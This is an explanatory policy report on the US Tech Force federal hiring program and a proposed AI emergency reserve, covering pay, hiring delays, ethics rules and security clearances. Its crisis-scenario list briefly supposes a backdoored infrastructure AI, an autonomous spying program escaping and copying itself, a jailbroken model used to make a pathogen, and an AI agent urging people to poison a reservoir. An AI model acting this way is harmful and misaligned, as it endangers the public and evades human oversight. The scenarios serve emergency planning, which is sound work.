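On December 15, 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, a program to bring about 1,000 technology employees into the government. Almost 20,000 had left that year. The program hires engineers, most of them early in their careers, for terms of up to two years, and borrows experienced managers from technology companies to lead them. By mid-November 2026, about 500 of the engineers were at work, half the original target but about twice as many people as the surge of 2023–24 hired in its first year.

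### Central screening and separate budgets

OPM finds and tests the candidates. According to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, applicants go through a technical assessment, a résumé review and a screening interview. OPM puts those who pass on a shared certificate, a list from which any participating agency can hire. An agency may hold its own interviews before it makes an offer. The hiring agency pays the engineer's salary and decides what she works on. The participants OPM named at launch included 13 of the 15 cabinet departments.

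Agencies appoint Tech Force engineers under Schedule A, so they do not have to rank applicants. The Institute for Law & AI, citing OPM's instructions, notes that the new teams usually report directly to the agency head or someone the head has chosen.

Kevin Hennecken, who runs the program at OPM, argued in *Generating Alpha at OPM* that it is an advantage for agencies to do the hiring. He said the Tech Force can grow faster because it draws on every agency's budget, and that an agency that has chosen and paid for an engineer will take more care to use her well. The second point addresses a problem described by GAO's panel, in which an agency hired AI staff before it had work for them.

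The first point is weaker because agencies wrote their budgets before the Tech Force existed. Paying 1,000 engineers the starting Washington salary for the program's grade would cost about $144 million a year before benefits. The Institute for Law & AI warned that without dedicated funding from Congress, some agencies would be able or willing to spend much less on the program than others.

### What the engineers earn

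News reports give different salary ranges. At the launch, Kupor told reporters that most recruits would enter at GS-13 or GS-14 and earn about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*. Fortune (2025) reported a range of $150,000 to $200,000, citing the program's website.

The June 2026 OPM memo from Kupor listed software engineers, data analysts and project managers for the Tech Force, all at GS-14 in the Washington area. OPM's 2026 pay scale for Washington sets GS-14 salaries from about $143,900 to $187,100. New federal employees normally start at the bottom step, so a recent graduate would start at roughly $144,000 unless the agency justifies a higher step. Nobody on this scale can earn $200,000, because the law caps pay at $197,200. A GS-14 employee can reach that cap only in the most expensive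 areas, such as San Francisco.

This is still unusually good pay for a junior federal job. The US Digital Corps, which has not taken a new class since President Trump returned to office, starts its fellows in Washington at GS-9 and $86,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Hennecken defended the higher grade by arguing that years of experience are a poor proxy for skill, and that someone who can do GS-14 work should get GS-14 pay. He also said that the pay gap with industry is smallest at the start of a career, so each extra dollar of salary has the most effect then.

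OPM has therefore found a way to raise pay for young engineers without new legislation. One drawback is that an IT specialist who took ten years to reach GS-13 may resent working next to a recent graduate who earns more. A person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the effect on morale was an open question, and that the candidates lacked the typical experience and skills of a GS-14. The arrangement also leaves little room for promotion, since the General Schedule has only one higher grade, and it does not help senior specialists whose pay is already close to the cap.

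### From 1,000 by March to 500 by November

Kupor originally hoped to hire all 1,000 people by the end of March 2026. These are the results that OPM officials reported:

| Date | Result |
| --- | --- |
| December 15, 2025 | Applications open |
| March 2026 | OPM sends agencies the first two candidate lists, after almost 10,000 applications |
| Mid-April 2026 | More than 700 names on three lists |
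| Late May 2026 | 180 to 200 people selected, about 10 at work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| November 17, 2026 | About 500 at work |

Hiring the first recruits was no faster than ordinary federal hiring. Hennecken reported on May 27 that about 10 were at work, 163 days after the launch and 114 days after the first round of applications closed. The average federal hire takes 101 days. Kupor, a former venture capitalist, told Nextgov/FCW that he was "learning the government hiring process does take time."

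The pace then increased, with about 440 people starting work between June and mid-November. That was nearly 90 a month, compared with about 34 hires a month in the best period of the earlier surge. In May, Hennecken set a new goal of 300 to 500 people by the end of summer, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The program may have met the lower end of that goal on time. An OPM spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the program would still reach 1,000.

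### Where candidates waited

Some candidates waited on OPM's lists for an agency to choose them. In early June, Kupor counted 911 people in the Tech Force pools who were ready to be hired. The memo listed possible causes of delay in selection, including a shortage of interviewers, questions about how to classify the job, and the need to confirm funding. Human resources offices were also confused about the rules. Agencies must normally give priority to qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs, and Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that OPM had to explain that this requirement does not apply to Tech Force appointments. He added that agencies were not used to hiring from central lists.

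In late May, about 190 of the 200 people whom agencies had selected still had no start date. Eric Sidle, the chief information officer of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, praised the candidates and told FedScoop that he would hire 50 to 100 of them if he could. But his department was just beginning background checks on the ones it had picked because it first had to overhaul its hiring process. At the Energy Department, chief information officer Dawn Zimmer said that even if Hennecken brought her 300 people, human resources might need a month to bring them on board, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*.

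Security clearances add to the delay for some jobs. Kupor said recruits would go through the normal clearance process, but that agencies had promised him they would do it quickly.

It is harder to tell how much veterans' preference slowed hiring. Federal law gives eligible veterans preference even in excepted jobs. In August Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult. FedScoop reported that he spent time on administrative leave because of the post. Other officials may now be reluctant to discuss the subject in public, so the lack of further complaints is weak evidence that the preference caused little delay.

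Budgets are probably the most serious of these obstacles. Agencies can work through confusion and slow paperwork, as the faster pace since June suggests, but managers cannot hire without money for the post.

### The Presidential Management Fellows

OPM had already run a program of this kind for decades. The Presidential Management Fellows program recruited people with advanced degrees. OPM vetted them and published a list of finalists (825 for 2024), and agencies then decided whether to interview or hire any of them. In the ten years before the program ended in 2025, on average half the finalists never got a federal job, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have deterred some agencies. Slow hiring may also have led finalists to take other jobs.

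So far the Tech Force has done about as well. If all 500 people at work in November had come from the 911 in the June pools, agencies would have placed 55 percent of the candidates. The true share is probably lower, because OPM has added candidates since June and agencies had selected some before the June count. But the Tech Force hires on a rolling basis, so some candidates still waiting will get jobs.

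A GS-14 salary may discourage agencies more than the earlier program's $8,000 fee did. An agency that hires a Tech Force engineer in Washington pays about $58,000 a year more than it would for a Digital Corps fellow, or about seven times the fee that put managers off. An engineer who is twice as useful as a fellow would be worth the extra money, but the manager has to find it before knowing how useful she will be.

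The General Services Administration organized the Digital Corps differently. It employed the fellows itself and lent them to agencies after asking fellows and agencies for their preferences. That spared the agencies most of the hiring work, but the 2024 class had only 70 fellows. The Institute for Law & AI suggested a compromise modeled on the system that assigns new doctors to hospitals. Candidates and agencies would rank each other, and OPM would make the matches. This could stop the best-known agencies from competing for the same few people, but it would work only if every agency in the match had a funded job to fill.

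### War Force and department-specific tracks

OPM has also begun to recruit for particular agencies. It started in March 2026 with NASA Force, for engineers and technologists who want to work on the space program. In early summer, OPM and the Pentagon announced War Force, which is meant to bring in "hundreds" of software engineers for up to two years, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces ‘War Force’ effort*. The job title is "forward deployed engineer," a software industry term for someone who works alongside a product's users and adapts it to their needs. Some recruits could work inside individual military units, and all must be able to obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance.

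The salary for these jobs starts at $125,776 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*). This is lower than the Washington figure because it is the GS-14 minimum for places without their own locality supplement. Applications closed on July 17, and the department planned interviews for late July and August. It is unclear how many of the 500 engineers at work in November joined through War Force.

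The Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by nearly 83,000 people between December 2024 and January 2026, and reportedly lost about 7,600 IT staff. If War Force hires 500 engineers, it will replace about one in fifteen of those IT staff. The recruits may well know more about AI than the people who left, but many of those who left ran networks or supported users, and the Pentagon still needs people to do that work.

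In July OPM told agencies to use the existing branches in their staffing plans, and in November Kupor previewed more department-specific recruiting like NASA Force. A department that asks for its own recruits, writes the job description and advertises under its own name has probably also set aside money to hire them, so this change could ease the problem that held back the first lists. Small agencies, such as the Small Business Administration, would benefit less because their names attract few engineers.

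### What the recruits do

The first Tech Force engineer to start work at OPM had graduated from college the year before. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that he wanted more Tech Force engineers to look for signs of fraud in data from the federal employees' health insurance program.

Most of the other projects also involve modernizing government systems or introducing AI into agencies' work. Kupor (*Making Government Cool Again*, 2025) mentioned replacing outdated software at the IRS and the Social Security Administration, and writing software to reform Medicare. Egypt Independent listed an IRS platform for Trump Accounts (a new type of savings account for children) and the use of AI in drones and other weapons. When OPM gathered officials and executives at the White House to discuss early results, the examples were better digital services and upgrades to old systems.

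The government needs this work because old tax and benefits systems affect millions of people, but it has little to do with testing the most advanced AI models. The Institute for Law & AI found that the program's project list covered AI implementation, application development, data modernization and digital services, but not AI evaluation. The institute recommended adding evaluation, partly because it might attract engineers who could not get the same experience in industry. In April, OPM added a cybersecurity role instead.

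The Commerce Department takes part in the Tech Force, so its testing office, CAISI, could in principle hire from the lists. However, testing whether someone can build a reliable web application is a poor way to find researchers who can design experiments on frontier models. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program has the same limitation. In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) placed 17 fellows at ten agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, but the projects GSA highlighted were about faster permits, cyber incident reporting and better care for veterans.

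AI coding tools now do much of what junior engineers used to do, which raises a doubt about the value of these jobs. Hennecken calls the program a bet that the government will need software engineers for many years. That bet is probably safe for a two-year term. Most agencies have plenty of old systems, and much of the work on one, such as an old tax system, is finding out what it does and persuading its owners to change it.

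The first Tech Force engineers will finish their terms around the middle of 2028. The Digital Corps was designed to lead to permanent jobs, but Kupor expects many Tech Force members to move to industry, and OPM has promised them a recruiting fair with the partner companies. The Institute proposed letting those who finish the program apply for permanent federal jobs for up to three years without competing against the general public. This would cost almost nothing and let the government rehire some of the people it had trained.

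### Managers from partner companies

The Tech Force's launch list named 29 partner companies. It included the advanced AI model developers Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and large federal contractors such as Palantir, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic was not on the list. By spring 2026 there were about 40 partners. Partners offer training, agree to consider Tech Force members for jobs, and nominate their own managers to lead the teams.

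Those managers take unpaid leave from their companies for a year or two and become federal employees. OPM planned to recruit more than 100, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), or roughly one for every ten engineers. In late May it had more than 15 candidates. The first manager started at OPM around the beginning of June, so the engineers were arriving well before most of their managers.

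From 2002 to 2007, a government-wide exchange sent federal IT staff to companies and brought company IT staff into government, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) recorded. Hennecken was therefore wrong to write that no earlier federal program had tried to work with the private sector. Assignments lasted three months to a year and could be extended by another year. Federal employees who went to a company then had to work for the government for as long as they had been away, or repay the cost.

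OPM now wants to send federal employees to companies again. At a conference in June, Hennecken said that NASA staff could already visit firms such as Boeing or Blue Origin, but as far as he knew only for a week or two, which he thought was too short to learn much. He told FedScoop afterwards that the companies he had spoken to about NASA Force were keen to exchange staff in both directions. Bills in both houses of Congress would create a dedicated exchange for NASA. If OPM builds a larger program, it should probably keep the old rule that employees owe the government a period of work after an exchange. Otherwise, a company could offer the best visitors a job before they returned to government.

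The Pentagon already exchanges IT and cybersecurity staff with companies under an authority that Congress passed in 2016. A company keeps paying any employee it lends to the department, and the law bars that employee from seeing nonpublic information that would be commercially valuable to the company.

In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth held the same job at Meta, and Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer. The fourth, Bob McGrew, had been OpenAI's chief research officer and was advising Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology projects. The officers were expected to serve about 120 hours a year, or 15 working days, less than half the time the NSCAI had proposed for civilian reservists.

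Reservists who serve this way can usually keep their company salaries. A reserve officer on active duty solely for training is legally a Special Government Employee, and the ban on outside pay does not cover such employees. They still may not work on matters in which they have a financial interest. That rule matters here because Palantir was already selling software to the Army, and the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million three days after the ceremony. Officials must have been preparing the award for months, so the timing does not show that the commissions influenced it. But the Army gave senior rank to executives of companies it buys from, and a competitor could reasonably wonder whether it would be treated equally.

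### An engineer with unvested shares

Managers who join the Tech Force fall under stricter rules because they work for the government full-time. Their main difficulty is stock, because technology companies pay much of an employee's compensation in restricted stock units. These are promises of shares that vest, or become the employee's, in installments if she stays with the company. Someone who resigns to join the government normally loses the installments that have not vested.

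In March 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, analyzed a typical case. The following example is based on that case, with some numbers added. In December 2024, a large, publicly traded company promises an engineer 1,200 shares in equal quarterly installments over three years. She joins a federal agency for 12 months in January 2026. By then she has received 400 shares and is due 800 more. At $200 a share, resigning from the company would cost her $160,000, more than a year's starting pay at GS-14. If she takes unpaid leave and the schedule continues, she receives another 400 shares, worth $80,000, while she works for the government.

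Two criminal laws apply. Section 209 of the federal criminal code bans outside pay for government work, and both the employee and the company can face prison or a fine for breaking it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) weighed six factors to decide whether there is an intentional, direct link between the payment and the government job:

| Factor | In this example |
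| --- | --- |
| Does the company do a lot of business with the agency? | It has contracts there, but they are a small part of the business of both |
| Can she influence the agency on the company's behalf? | Not if she stays out of everything that affects the company |
| Does the company say it is paying her for government service? | No, it confirms in writing that it is not |
| Does the payment have another motive? | Yes, the company promised the shares for her work there, before any talk of a government job |
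| Do people outside government get the same payment? | Yes, so do colleagues on other kinds of leave |
| Does the company distribute the shares on a basis unrelated to government service? | Yes, on the standard schedule |

The lawyers concluded that the shares can generally keep vesting. They would probably have concluded otherwise if the company had given her extra shares for joining the government.

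Section 208 forbids her to work on any particular matter in which she has a financial interest. Because the company still employs her, its interests count as hers. If the agency is choosing a new cloud provider and her company bids, she cannot help write the requirements or score the bids. She can fix the agency's payment software, as long as the work does not affect what the agency buys from her company or its rivals. The agency can waive the ban in writing if it decides that her interest is too small to affect her judgment, but that would be hard to justify when $160,000 is at stake.

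The Justice Department did not examine this second law. At OPM's request, the department's lawyers assumed that Tech Force members would stay out of anything affecting their companies. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, called the opinion a "modest, but powerful step" and promised more exchange programs. The opinion removes the main financial obstacle for people like this engineer, but each agency's ethics office must still work out what she is allowed to do.

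Some of OPM's other assumptions also fit the program badly. It told the lawyers that the target recruit was young and relatively inexperienced, but an OPM spokesperson said the opinion would mostly apply to the managers. It also described Tech Force members as GS-14 staff who would work on discrete projects, not in policymaking positions. But Kupor had told applicants that they would work directly with the most senior leaders of cabinet agencies, which could let them influence policy whatever their grade.

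The lawyers also did not consider possible complications with shares in startups. OpenAI, xAI and Anduril were all privately held when they became partners, so the opinion gives less certainty to people from some of the companies with the most expertise in advanced AI.

### Current knowledge and company influence

The best argument for borrowing people from industry is that their knowledge is current. An engineer who was deploying AI models last month knows which products work, what they should cost and which vendor promises to ignore. A career employee who last worked in industry in 2019 would have to relearn most of this. Kupor pointed out that less than 2 percent of American workers are in the federal workforce, and argued that the government should make it easier for the other 98 percent to serve temporarily. The Partnership for Public Service also judged, in *The Benefits, Challenges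 and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* (2021), that exchanges can strengthen the federal workforce and help agencies keep up with new technology.

Ethics lawyers worry about whose interests these people will serve. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, told Nextgov/FCW that people the government wants from industry should leave their companies first. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, said that giving advice on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" when he worked there.

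Recusal, meaning staying out of matters that affect one's own company, works well against a manager steering a contract to her employer, but less well against habit. A manager who has used one company's tools for ten years may design a system around them without any thought of profit, and switching may then be expensive for the agency. Other employees may also hesitate to criticize a product in front of a colleague whose company makes it.

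A related problem is that many of the engineers who hold no company stock hope to work for a partner company after their two years, a prospect OPM has advertised as one of the program's main attractions. Section 208 applies once an engineer is negotiating for a particular job, but not while she only hopes for one. For most of her term, she can therefore legally help evaluate the products of a company she wants to join. The same is true of any federal employee who plans to leave, but few federal programs introduce their employees to potential employers.

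The seriousness of these conflicts of interest depends on the work. For someone modernizing a benefits system, they should be limited to a few purchases, and the agency gains a skilled manager it could not otherwise afford. Conflicts are much harder to avoid in an office that tests or regulates AI models. A person on leave from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models, and her findings about a competitor's model could also affect OpenAI's business. Recusing her from work on both would leave her with little to do, but recusing her only from work on OpenAI would leave a company's employee judging its rivals. Such an office would do better to hire people who have left their companies and sold their shares, even if it has to pay them more.

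There is hardly any evidence either way so far, because the first manager started only in June 2026. If OPM published each manager's company, agency and recusals, outsiders could check whether agencies start buying more from the companies that lend them staff.

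## Security clearances and a reserve of experts for AI emergencies

The Tech Force hires engineers for up to two years, so they are still useful after a four-month wait to start. An agency that has just found a compromised AI system in the power grid would need help that week. The most detailed plan for providing it is the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues at the institute and two partners, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA. The paper proposed a reserve of outside experts, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered OPM to start organizing one. For most members, the slowest step would be getting a security clearance.

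### How the government grants a clearance

A clearance is a decision that someone is eligible to see classified information, usually up to the Secret or Top Secret level. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each applicant for a job that requires access, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for contractors. So an AI researcher who wants to help in a future crisis can't get cleared first and look for a role later.

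Once she has a sponsor, the engineer fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses and jobs, foreign contacts, finances, criminal record and drug use. Her sponsor checks it and sends it to the investigators, who usually work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). In early 2026 DCSA rejected 3.4 percent of these submissions at the start, and each rejection delayed the process by an average of 12.5 days, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide from the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net.

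Investigators check an engineer's police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview her and people who know her. Adjudicators then weigh the results against 13 guidelines covering matters such as foreign influence, debt and drug use. A relative abroad or an old debt does not automatically disqualify her, because adjudicators also consider how serious and recent a problem is and whether she was honest about it.

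An expert with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to see sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence that agencies divide into compartments to protect their sources and methods. An agency has to decide that the expert needs the information, approve the expert's access, provide a briefing and obtain a signed nondisclosure agreement. Some agencies also require a polygraph. Roughly 900,000 of the 1.26 million people with Top Secret clearances have SCI access, according to the *Security Clearance Guide 2026*.

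If a cleared expert moves to another agency, the new agency should normally accept her existing clearance, a principle called reciprocity. But it can still ask for a polygraph she has not taken, and it may separately check whether she is suitable for federal employment. The Institute for Law & AI wants agencies to honor reciprocity more consistently and run the suitability and security reviews at the same time.

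### How long it takes

Official figures differ widely because they cover different groups of people and different parts of the process:

| Measure | Period | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors, average of all cases | Latest release | 176 for the two main stages | 243 |
| Contractors, fastest 90 percent | Oct.–Dec. 2025 | 156 | 227 |
| Whole government, start to finish | Oct.–Dec. 2025 | 92 (first published as 104) | 205 |
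| Investigation only, fastest 90 percent | Jan.–Mar. 2026 | 44 | 57 |
| Official target, start to finish | Current | 40 | 75 |

The contractor figures, which come from DCSA, are probably the best guide for an engineer from a technology company, because the government-wide averages include a very large number of military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process*, 2026). DCSA used to report the fastest 90 percent of cases and now reports the average of all of them, according to ClearanceJobs, so the rise from 227 to 243 days does not mean that the process slowed down.

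In the latest figures, a Top Secret investigation took 97 days and adjudication 126. For Secret cases, investigation took 59 days and adjudication 117. Adjudication now takes up more than half the wait, so hiring more investigators would not shorten the engineer's wait much unless the government also hired adjudicators.

The government has been trying to speed up vetting since 2018 through a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. Its main change is continuous vetting, in which automated record checks replace the full reinvestigations that cleared staff used to undergo every few years. DCSA's backlog fell from about 259,000 cases in mid-2024 to about 101,000 in March 2026. The *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a progress report from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform, described investigations as the fastest in over a decade, but total vetting times remain far above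 the targets.

A new computer system for background investigations is another weak point, and GAO has urged faster progress on it, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. DCSA is also experimenting with AI. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wanted AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a human. The saving presumably applies to particular tasks, since average case times would be much shorter if whole cases took hours.

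There is some reason to doubt all these figures. In December 2025 GAO found that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate. Jones reports in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council revised one quarter's figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without saying so.

### Interim clearances

An interim clearance lets someone begin classified work while the full investigation continues. Officials can grant one after reviewing the questionnaire and making a few quick record checks, and they can withdraw it at any time. In an emergency, an interim clearance would be the obvious way to bring in an engineer who had never held a clearance, and the institute recommends using them more.

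Agencies differ in how willing they are to let engineers start work before the full investigation ends, mainly because they face different risks. If the investigation later turns up a serious problem, the office that let the engineer in early takes the blame, while few people notice the work she finished in the meantime. An office that handles Secret-level software may accept that risk, but an intelligence agency has more to lose and will usually wait.

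Agencies also don't have to accept each other's interim clearances, so in a crisis, when the response team is likely to come from several agencies, some members might not be able to read the others' files. Applicants with close relatives abroad are less likely to get an interim clearance, even if they would pass the full investigation, and AI researchers often have foreign ties.

### Seven crises and the people they would need

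To find out whom the government would have to call, O'Brien and colleagues first asked AI security practitioners to suggest crises. They kept those that could plausibly happen within two to five years, that clearly fell to the federal government and in which AI experts could add a lot to the existing response. After several rounds of expert review they had seven:

- A company's model works out secret details of US spy satellite coverage from public information.
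- A military warning system raises threat levels on bad data and skips the required check by two human analysts.
- A foreign state activates a hidden backdoor in an AI system that protects critical infrastructure.
- An autonomous spying program escapes during a test and copies itself across networks.
- Hackers steal and publish a frontier model that is good at biological design.
- Attackers get around a model's safeguards and use it to create and release a new pathogen.
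- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to get people to put it in a reservoir.

The authors assigned no probabilities and warned that a real crisis might look like none of these. For each one they listed the expertise required, drawn from eight categories. Counting across the lists gives a rough idea of which people would be useful most often:

| Category | Typical task in a crisis | Crises that need it |
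| --- | --- | --- |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Find out what a model can do and how it fails | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model misbehaves | 6 |
| Multi-agent interactions | Trace how several AI systems affect each other | 4 |
| Engineering and hardware | Monitor computing use, roll back or shut down a system | 4 |
| Adversarial defense | Remove backdoors, protect model weights | 4 |
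| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or leaked data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check security controls against standards | 1 |
| Application-layer security | Stop jailbreaks and malicious prompts | 0 |

The zero is odd because the pathogen scenario begins with a jailbreak, so the lists are clearly imprecise. But the top of the table is probably right. In any AI emergency, someone has to establish what the model can do, and a small reserve should start with people who have that skill.

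The paper then looked for such people through interviews with current and former officials, consultations with outside experts and searches of public information. It concluded that the overwhelming majority work outside the federal government. Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, while research centers such as MITRE and RAND have fewer specialists but more people with clearances. Universities and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR have useful niche skills. Inside government, the paper found small, overstretched teams and very few people who understood both AI and a second field such as biology.

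This was not a complete count, because companies are reluctant to describe their staff and interviewees reported that even the government has no database of its cleared AI specialists. The general picture is hard to dispute, though, and the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, reached a similar view the same month, describing expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in "a handful of companies" (CNAS 2025).

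### Three ways to hire them

The authors compared federal hiring routes and judged three the most promising for short emergency service:

| | IPA assignment | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is eligible | Staff of universities, research centers and nonprofits, after 90 days with that employer | Anyone with the expertise, including company staff | Usually anyone, though one version is only for university faculty |
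| Work allowed | Almost anything except supervising federal staff | Nothing that regular employees already do, and no supervising | Broad, depending on the version |
| Who pays | Agency, lender or both; a foundation can fund the lender | Agency, up to a rate of about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nobody if the expert waives pay | Agency |
| Usual time | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Potentially short, but internal reviews slow it down | Weeks to months |
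| How long it can last | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | Indefinitely for occasional work | From 60 days a year to four years, or indefinitely for occasional work, depending on the version |

The IPA column does not apply to an engineer at a frontier AI company, because her employer is ineligible. A consultant appointment suits her better, because she can legally keep her company salary if she waives her government pay, and she then costs the agency almost nothing. However, a reviewer might object that the agency's own staff already test models, and might narrow her role or reject the appointment.

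Schedule A mostly avoids that problem. An agency can't use the version for a "critical hiring need" to keep someone on call for years, because an appointment lasts only 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. Another version covers technical experts who consult from time to time, and their appointments can continue indefinitely if they work less than half-time. OPM can also create a new version for AI emergencies without asking Congress. That is probably the easiest legal fix, though the hiring agency would have to pay the engineer itself.

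Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignments make the most sense for university researchers whose employers will keep paying them, but the university can end the assignment at any time. One academic said that universities can be hard to persuade even in ordinary times and with plenty of notice.

### A crisis on the calendar

In the infrastructure scenario, a group of regional grid operators relies on an AI system to detect cyberattacks. A week after a foreign adversary invades a US ally, power flows begin to fluctuate without explanation, but the system reports no problems. The operators suspect a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that a secret signal can switch on. Leaving the system running may help the attackers, but turning it off would remove the operators' best defense.

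Suppose the federal government steps in on Monday, January 4, 2027, and wants an engineer from an AI company who is a US citizen but has never held a clearance:

| Date | No preparation | Engineer already hired and cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 4 | Agency starts looking for experts | Agency calls her |
| January 5–8 | Agency identifies her and asks if she is willing | Her company releases her; she gets a briefing and starts work |
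| Early April to early July | Hiring finishes | She has probably gone home |
| Early July 2027 to January 2028 or later | She gets Top Secret access with SCI | |

The left-hand column combines the paper's estimates of three to six months for hiring and six months to more than a year for the clearance. At DCSA's current average for contractors, the Top Secret clearance alone would arrive on September 4. That date is optimistic because it assumes the clearance process starts on the first day, whereas agencies normally wait until they have made a tentative offer.

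Almost all of this work can happen before the crisis. An agency can choose an engineer, appoint her for occasional work, review her finances, get her cleared, train her with the people she would join, and agree on terms with her employer. When the crisis comes, her employer still has to release her, and the agency has to check that she has no conflict of interest in the incident and brief her on the relevant classified information. These steps could take a few days, provided the agency has kept her paperwork current.

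The agency can also assign part of the work to people without clearances. In the grid scenario, the software belongs to private operators, and an engineer could search it for a backdoor without seeing the intelligence about who planted it. Four of the seven crises start in private companies or with a stolen commercial model. In the other three, much of the essential evidence is classified from the beginning, and an engineer without a clearance could do little to help.

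### The reserve corps and its rivals

The Institute for Law & AI's plan called for a National AI Reserve Corps, a standing group of experts from companies, universities and research centers who would get security clearances in advance and train together regularly. When called, they would serve for short periods as Special Government Employees, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The institute suggested placing the corps in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Members would mostly wait for an emergency, unlike the civilian reservists the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) proposed in 2021, who would have worked at least 38 days every year.

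Paying 200 reservists at the top consultant rate for ten training days a year would cost about $1.3 million, compared with nearly $33 million for 200 full-time staff at the same rate. The reserve figure excludes exercises, background investigations and the office that runs the program, but the difference is large enough to cover those costs. But unlike full-time staff, reservists do hardly any useful work in years without a crisis.

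Retainer contracts are the main alternative. An agency would pay a company or research center to keep cleared experts available and send them when asked, or add an emergency clause to an existing contract. It could also sign a flexible contract with several suppliers in advance and issue orders as needs arise. The experts remain their employer's staff, so the agency avoids federal hiring, and the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees do not apply to them in the same way. These contracts take a long time to set up and probably would not fill every gap. They would probably work best with research centers that already have cleared staff.

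Other proposals put less weight on a special corps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Onboarding Critical Talent in Days* calls for a federal pool of scientists and engineers whom agencies could bring in quickly under existing rules. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues for hiring AI experts and creating offices that anticipate new developments. Both proposals would also be useful outside an emergency, but experts in a pool who had passed an assessment and not a background investigation would still have to wait for clearances.

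On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave OPM 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. The White House fact sheet describes this as "establishing" the reserve, but OPM only has to begin that work by the deadline. The memorandum provided no money. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it in *America's military is racing to integrate AI* as recognition that surge capacity is a national security need.

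The 120 days ended on October 3. On December 1, OPM briefly put a draft recruitment site online by mistake, according to *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Washington Sun. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, probably as Special Government Employees. They would need to be US citizens with security clearances and would not advise on matters tied to their own employers.

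If applicants must already hold a clearance, OPM could build the reserve quickly, but mostly from defense contractors and former officials. Many of the researchers who know the newest models best would be ineligible. If OPM instead sponsors clearances for the people it selects, the first uncleared recruits would probably not be ready until the second half of 2027.

### Who would actually come

A reserve is only useful if its members are available in an emergency, and their employers may need them for the same one. After the theft of a frontier model, the company that built it would want all its security staff, and its rivals would be rushing to protect their own models. Legal job protection would stop a company from firing an engineer who left to serve, but the company could still offer her a large bonus to stay. She might be free to accept it, since the draft site described the reserve's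 members as volunteers.

Reserve members should sometimes stay at their own companies during an emergency. If a model is stolen, the people who built it can probably do more good there than in a federal office, and the government most needs someone independent who can check what the company tells it. The reserve should therefore have more members than any single crisis requires and take only a few from each company. It should also draw heavily on research centers and universities, which are less likely to be victims of an attack.

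Citizenship is a harder limit. Non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, according to White House figures cited by the Institute for Law & AI. Some have since become citizens, but the rest generally cannot get a clearance, however long they have lived in the country. One version of Schedule A lets agencies hire non-citizens when no qualified citizen is available, but it does not make them eligible for a clearance. The practical answer is to give these researchers unclassified work, which would require a second list of people the government can call on without clearing them.

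Past drug use disqualifies some citizens from clearances and deters others from applying. The law bars current users of illegal drugs from holding a clearance, while adjudicators judge past use by how recent and frequent it was. The institute is particularly worried about Silicon Valley, where it thinks drug use is more common. It suggests looking back over a shorter period or granting more waivers to low-risk experts. Nobody seems to know how many AI specialists these rules keep out. Clearer rules might help as much as looser ones, since a researcher with a well-paid job has little reason to spend months finding out whether her drug use in graduate school disqualifies her.

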